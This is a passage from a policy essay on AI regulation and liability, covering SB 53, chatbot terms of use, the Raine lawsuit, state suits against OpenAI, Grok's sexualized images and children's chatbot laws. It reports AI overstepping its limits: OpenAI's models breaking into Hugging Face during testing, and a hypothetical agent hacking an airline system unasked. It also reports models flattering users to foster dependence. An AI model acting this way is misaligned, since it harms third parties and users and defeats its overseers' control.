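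SB 53 therefore holds a company to its commitments but lets the company change them, so "freezing" is not quite the right word for the law's effect. The company may even have a reason to make fewer or vaguer promises. Suppose one developer's framework promises outside tests before every release, and a rival's says only that it will consider them. If both skip the tests, only the first has broken the law. The European approach limits this problem because the code specifies much of what a framework must contain, though companies still set their own thresholds.

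The size of the fine matters too. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.01 percent of revenue, while the European maximum would be $300 million. If stopping a risky project would cost that developer $50 million, California's fine alone would not persuade it to stop, though bad publicity from a lawsuit might have more influence.

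Whether the level freezes will depend on what California does next. SB 53 requires a yearly review from 2027 of which models and developers it covers, but not of what they must do. It also overrides any rules on frontier developers' catastrophic risks that Californian cities and counties have adopted since the start of 2025, so no local government can go further. On the other hand, the statute gave people something to amend, and OpenAI's request of August 2026 and the laws on evaluators came within a year of Newsom signing it.

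### Why these cases cannot settle the cause

The same pledges covered nearly all of these places, so they can't by themselves explain why California legislated and Britain didn't. But they may have had an effect everywhere. Suppose that without the pledges a law had a 90 percent chance of passing in Europe and a 40 percent chance in Britain, and that the pledges lowered both by 20 percentage points. Europe would still probably legislate and Britain still probably wouldn't, so the outcomes would look the same as if the pledges had done nothing.

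The governments also influenced one another. Hochul modelled her changes on California's law, OpenAI cited the European code when it asked California for an exemption, and Britain held back from legislating with Washington's position in mind. McNerney's office said California was acting because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to. The seven cases are therefore more like one connected history than separate experiments, and each government also had its own elections, industries and fears of losing investment.

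California in 2024 and 2025 is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because the bills' author, the governor and most of the companies stayed the same. The pledges were in place both times, but SB 1047 failed in 2024 and SB 53 became law in 2025. However, SB 53 required much less, and the federal executive order had been revoked in the meantime. The outcome fits both the view that pledges serve as drafts for legislation, and so made SB 53 acceptable, and the view that they head off laws, and so made SB 53 look like enough when a bill closer to SB 1047 might have passed.

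Comparing the harm in each place doesn't help either, because a company usually releases the same model everywhere. If SB 53 makes OpenAI more careful, people in London benefit as much as people in Los Angeles, and they can read the framework that California made OpenAI publish. Britain could then look as safe as California without passing a law, and its ministers might credit the pledges.

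## What AI companies tell users and courts about responsibility

AI companies' pledges cover their own conduct, while their terms of use set out what customers must do and who pays if something goes wrong. Few people read these contracts, but companies have relied on them after someone was hurt.

### What users agree to

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat offered European consumers in November 2025. Two people separately answered the same 59 questions about each set of terms, and a colleague with experience of legal terms settled their disagreements. All six companies made users solely responsible for both what they typed and the chatbot's output. None accepted liability for the output or explained how users could control it.

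The terms that apply to Americans are similar. The table compares OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), the *Terms of Service* (2026) for Grok from SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), and Microsoft's Copilot terms (2025).

| Chatbot | What the user answers for | Minimum age | Must the user cover the company's losses if others sue over that use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Inputs and outputs | 13, with a parent's permission under 18 | Only if the user is a business |
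| Claude | Inputs, and anything Claude does on the user's behalf | 18 | Yes |
| Grok | Inputs, outputs, and anything Grok does on the user's behalf | 13, with a parent's permission under 18; the parent answers for all use | Yes |
| Copilot | Anything Copilot does on the user's behalf, and any response the user shares | Usually 13 | Yes |

SpaceXSI goes furthest, making ordinary customers solely responsible for the effects of using Grok and for "ensuring appropriate safeguards, testing, and monitoring are in place", though customers have no access to the model's inner workings. Microsoft wrote that Copilot was "for entertainment purposes only". After people noticed, it called the phrase "legacy language" from Copilot's early days as a search companion and promised to change it, according to ITPro.

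The contracts also limit what an injured user can recover. OpenAI caps its liability at $100 or the last twelve months' fees, whichever is greater, so someone who pays $20 a month could get at most $240. Anthropic counts only six months' fees, so the same user could get at most $120. OpenAI also requires private arbitration for most disputes and bars class actions, unless the user opts out of arbitration within 30 days.

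These clauses apply only as far as the law allows, and courts may refuse to enforce a liability cap after a death or serious injury. They also can't bind anyone who never agreed to them, such as a person shown in a fake photograph or a state government.

Companies have a fair argument for putting some of the responsibility on users. Only the user knows why they asked a question and what they will do with the answer, and a company that answers hundreds of millions of people, many of them for free, can't insure every reply. But users control only their own words, and Pandit and colleagues point out that an output also depends on the model and on hidden instructions from the company.

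### Warnings, lessons and parental controls

ChatGPT displays a warning below the text box that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. Other chatbots have similar warnings. Such a warning leaves the checking to users and changes nothing else in the product. It is useful to someone looking up a date or a tax rule, but less useful to someone who is lonely or delusional, because it doesn't cover the danger that the chatbot will agree with them too readily.

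Education programmes also don't change the product. In July 2025 Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to put $23 million into an academy run with the American Federation of Teachers, a trade union, to train teachers to use AI. Such training could help pupils recognise bad answers, but it also introduces future customers to the companies' products.

Parental controls change the product, but only for families that use them. OpenAI introduced them in September 2025. A parent who links their account to a teenager's can restrict some features and receives an alert if OpenAI's systems detect signs of serious distress. OpenAI also announced in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact whom it could notify. In January 2026 it began estimating which users were under 18 and automatically applying stricter settings to them.

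The automatic settings could protect more teenagers than the parental controls. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 teenagers would come to harm without any protection. If one family in five uses parental controls, and the controls prevent half of the cases in those families, they protect 100 teenagers. An automatic setting that prevents only 30 percent of all cases protects 300. The real gap may be wider, because parents who set up controls probably watch their children more closely anyway.

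### The Raine case

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They allege in their complaint that ChatGPT mentioned suicide about six times as often as Adam did, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet the conversations continued (Arshad, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, 2025). They also allege that OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

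In November 2025, OpenAI's lawyers argued that, to the extent that anything had "caused" the death, it was Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" (Futurism). They wrote that he had broken the terms by using ChatGPT without a parent's permission and by using it for self-harm. They also said that ChatGPT had pointed him to sources of help more than 100 times and that he had disguised his intentions to get past its safeguards (The Decoder, *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

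The argument about the terms seems the weakest part of this defence. A rule requiring a parent's permission protects few children if the company doesn't ask the parent, and a rule against self-harm is unlikely to stop somebody who is already considering it. The hundred referrals are better evidence for OpenAI because they show that its safeguards often worked as designed, but they also suggest that the system detected a possible danger a hundred times and continued the conversation.

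OpenAI's lawyers also drew attention to Adam's life. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that its answer to the lawsuit included "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances", though the company filed the chat transcripts under seal. Futurism reports that the lawyers asked for a list of people who had attended his funeral, and for eulogies and photographs. Cigarette companies' lawyers used to make the smoker's life an issue at trial in much the same way. OpenAI has more reason to do this, because the causes of a suicide are hard to separate.

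No court appears to have decided whether a user breaking the terms excuses the company. California has since combined many of the cases against OpenAI into one proceeding. The nearest ruling comes from a suit against Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, over the death of a 14-year-old boy in Florida. In May 2025 a federal judge let the case proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury weighed the boy's conduct against the companies'.

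In other cases, adults allegedly relied on bad advice. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical guidance led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The parents of a woman with epilepsy say that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). OpenAI tells users in its terms and warnings not to treat output as a substitute for professional advice, which is much more relevant to these cases than to Adam's. But users can't tell from a general warning which answer is wrong, and a confident, detailed answer can easily outweigh the warning.

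### The states' suits

State attorneys general rely mainly on what OpenAI said about its product. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue the company. Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens by citing OpenAI's web page about parental controls and answering, "Not so." The state alleges that OpenAI put releasing products quickly ahead of safety, ignored repeated warnings and falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. In September, according to Lau and colleagues, the state asked for an order barring OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If a judge granted the order, the lawsuit would produce a stricter rule than any Congress has passed.

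On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. They cite models that flatter users and imitate emotion as evidence that the company was trying to make people dependent on its models.

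Suing for deception avoids much of the argument about misuse. In a wrongful-death case, a jury may have to divide the blame between the company and the person who died. In a deception case, the central question is whether the company's statements would mislead people, and a false statement about safety is still false if a teenager got round a safeguard. OpenAI's terms don't help the company much either, since no state agreed to them. The states still have to prove that particular statements were false, and a word such as "safe" may be too vague for that.

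The states also count an unfulfilled voluntary pledge to devote more computing power to safety research among OpenAI's misleading assurances. In 2023 the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superhuman AI, but it disbanded the team the following year. A promise with no penalty attached may therefore still hurt a company in court, as the FTC's cases against false privacy claims suggested.

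OpenAI responded that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. The gunman in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University had allegedly used ChatGPT. In a suit over the shooting, OpenAI argued instead that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

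That argument could well succeed if the gunman's questions looked ordinary. It would be harder to make in a case like Raine's, where the company's systems had flagged hundreds of messages. A company that scans conversations for danger learns things that a kitchen knife maker can't. But if courts held it responsible for everything it might have noticed, it would have a reason either to stop scanning or to report many innocent people to the police.

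### Grok's images

In late December 2025, users of X, Musk's social network, began asking Grok to undress real people in photographs, including children. Common Sense Media (2026) reports nearly 6,700 requests an hour for sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images by early January. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) gives a total of at least 20,000 images since 25 December. At the hourly rate above, requests would reach that total in about three hours, so the two sources probably counted different things.

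The company's position changed within eleven days:

- 3 January 2026: X said that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) noted that it offered no apology and announced no change to Grok.
- The following week: X limited the generation and editing of images to paying subscribers. On 12 January the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation.
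- 14 January: X said it had blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for all users. It also blocked the generation of such images in places where they are illegal, according to DW. Musk meanwhile blamed "adversarial hacking of Grok", as Lawfare recounts.

The users who requested these pictures were plainly at fault, and threatening to suspend them was reasonable. But X could also change the product, and did so less than two weeks after several governments objected. X had therefore chosen to act against users first. The same week, new terms took effect that explicitly made X's users responsible for "prompts" and "outputs", according to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*. X had announced those terms before it changed Grok in January, so they were not simply a reaction to the criticism.

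In July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the company was also defending suits that blamed Grok itself. Both can be held responsible. The man may deserve punishment for what he made, and xAI may still owe compensation to the people in the pictures for making the material so easy to produce.

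Courts have so far ruled only on procedure. A federal judge in California let women suing over sexual deepfakes stay anonymous because they reasonably feared retaliation. In September, Grok's maker failed to get their case paused or moved to Texas, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports.

On 23 November the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon also sued (Barmann, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, 2026). They allege that the company built a "spicy mode" to produce nudity (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026). If they prove this, the company will struggle to describe the images as misuse.

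### What users could know and control

The test from the older industries is whether users know the risk, can control it and bear the harm themselves. The results are quite different in these cases.

| User | Knew the risk? | Could control it? | Who bore the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult who had Grok undress a stranger | Yes | Yes | The person in the picture |
| Adult who followed wrong medical advice | In general, but not which answer was wrong | Yes, by asking a doctor | The user |
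| Teenager in a mental health crisis | Hardly | Very little | The teenager and the family |
| Customer whose AI agent breaks into a system unasked | Probably not | Only by supervising it closely or not using it | The system's owner |

The adult who relied on medical advice comes closest to passing, provided the company didn't encourage that reliance. OpenAI's publicity makes this less clear. In February 2026 OpenAI wrote that people use ChatGPT for "navigating complex healthcare systems". Somebody could confuse that with getting a diagnosis, though the two are different.

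The person who made the Grok images is to blame, because they knew and controlled a great deal. But the company can't use that person's choice to excuse itself to the woman in the photograph, who had no say in it and may never have used Grok. Suspending the user's account wouldn't remove copies of the picture that other people had already saved.

Frontier risks fit the test even less well. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing them internally, so there was no customer to blame. The risk to the public came from decisions about monitoring and isolation that only OpenAI could make. The October suits cite this incident, and Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

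The terms could still shift blame to customers once agents are on sale. Anthropic, Microsoft and SpaceXSI make users responsible for what an agent does on their behalf. If someone asks an agent to find a cheap flight and it breaks into an airline's booking system to get one, the terms, read literally, would make the customer responsible for a crime they neither requested nor foresaw. Blaming the customer would be fair if they had told the agent to break in.

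Even when a user is entirely at fault, making only the user pay may not prevent the harm or compensate the victims. A criminal with $50,000 who uses a model to do $100 million of damage can repay only 0.05 percent of it. The company might have prevented the attack for much less than it cost the victims. The objection that opponents of SB 1047 raised to developer liability is reasonable for ordinary crimes, but weaker for disasters that no user could pay for.

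Under a California law that took effect in January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer defend itself by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that someone else shared the blame, so a defence like OpenAI's in the Raine case remains possible.

### Laws on children and chatbots

Lawmakers have mostly responded by putting duties on the companies. California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. It also lets injured people sue.

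Governor Newsom signed that law in October 2025 but vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless the chatbot was not foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm and certain other dangers. Newsom feared that the bill would amount to a ban, and argued that teenagers needed to learn how to use AI safely. This is probably the clearest case in which an argument about educating users helped defeat a rule about the product. But the argument came from the governor, who signed a binding law on the same subject that day, and his worry about a ban was serious.

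Over the following year OpenAI, the industry's largest chatbot maker, moved towards regulation. OpenAI and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of media, had proposed rival ballot measures in California. In January 2026 the two merged their measures into one that included parental controls and independent safety audits.

In September Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, along with twelve other bills on children's online safety. Lau and colleagues report that it requires companies that run companion chatbots to maintain crisis procedures and parental controls and undergo outside child safety audits. OpenAI already had parental controls, so that requirement made an existing practice mandatory, much as SB 53 did with safety frameworks. The audit requirement went further, because the companies would no longer be the only ones judging whether their protections worked.

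AI companies have argued that parents or children, rather than the companies, should be responsible mainly in contracts and in court, where they aim to avoid paying for a particular injury. There is no clear record of them using this argument against SB 1119. A company may well support a law requiring parental controls and still tell a jury that the parents failed to use them.
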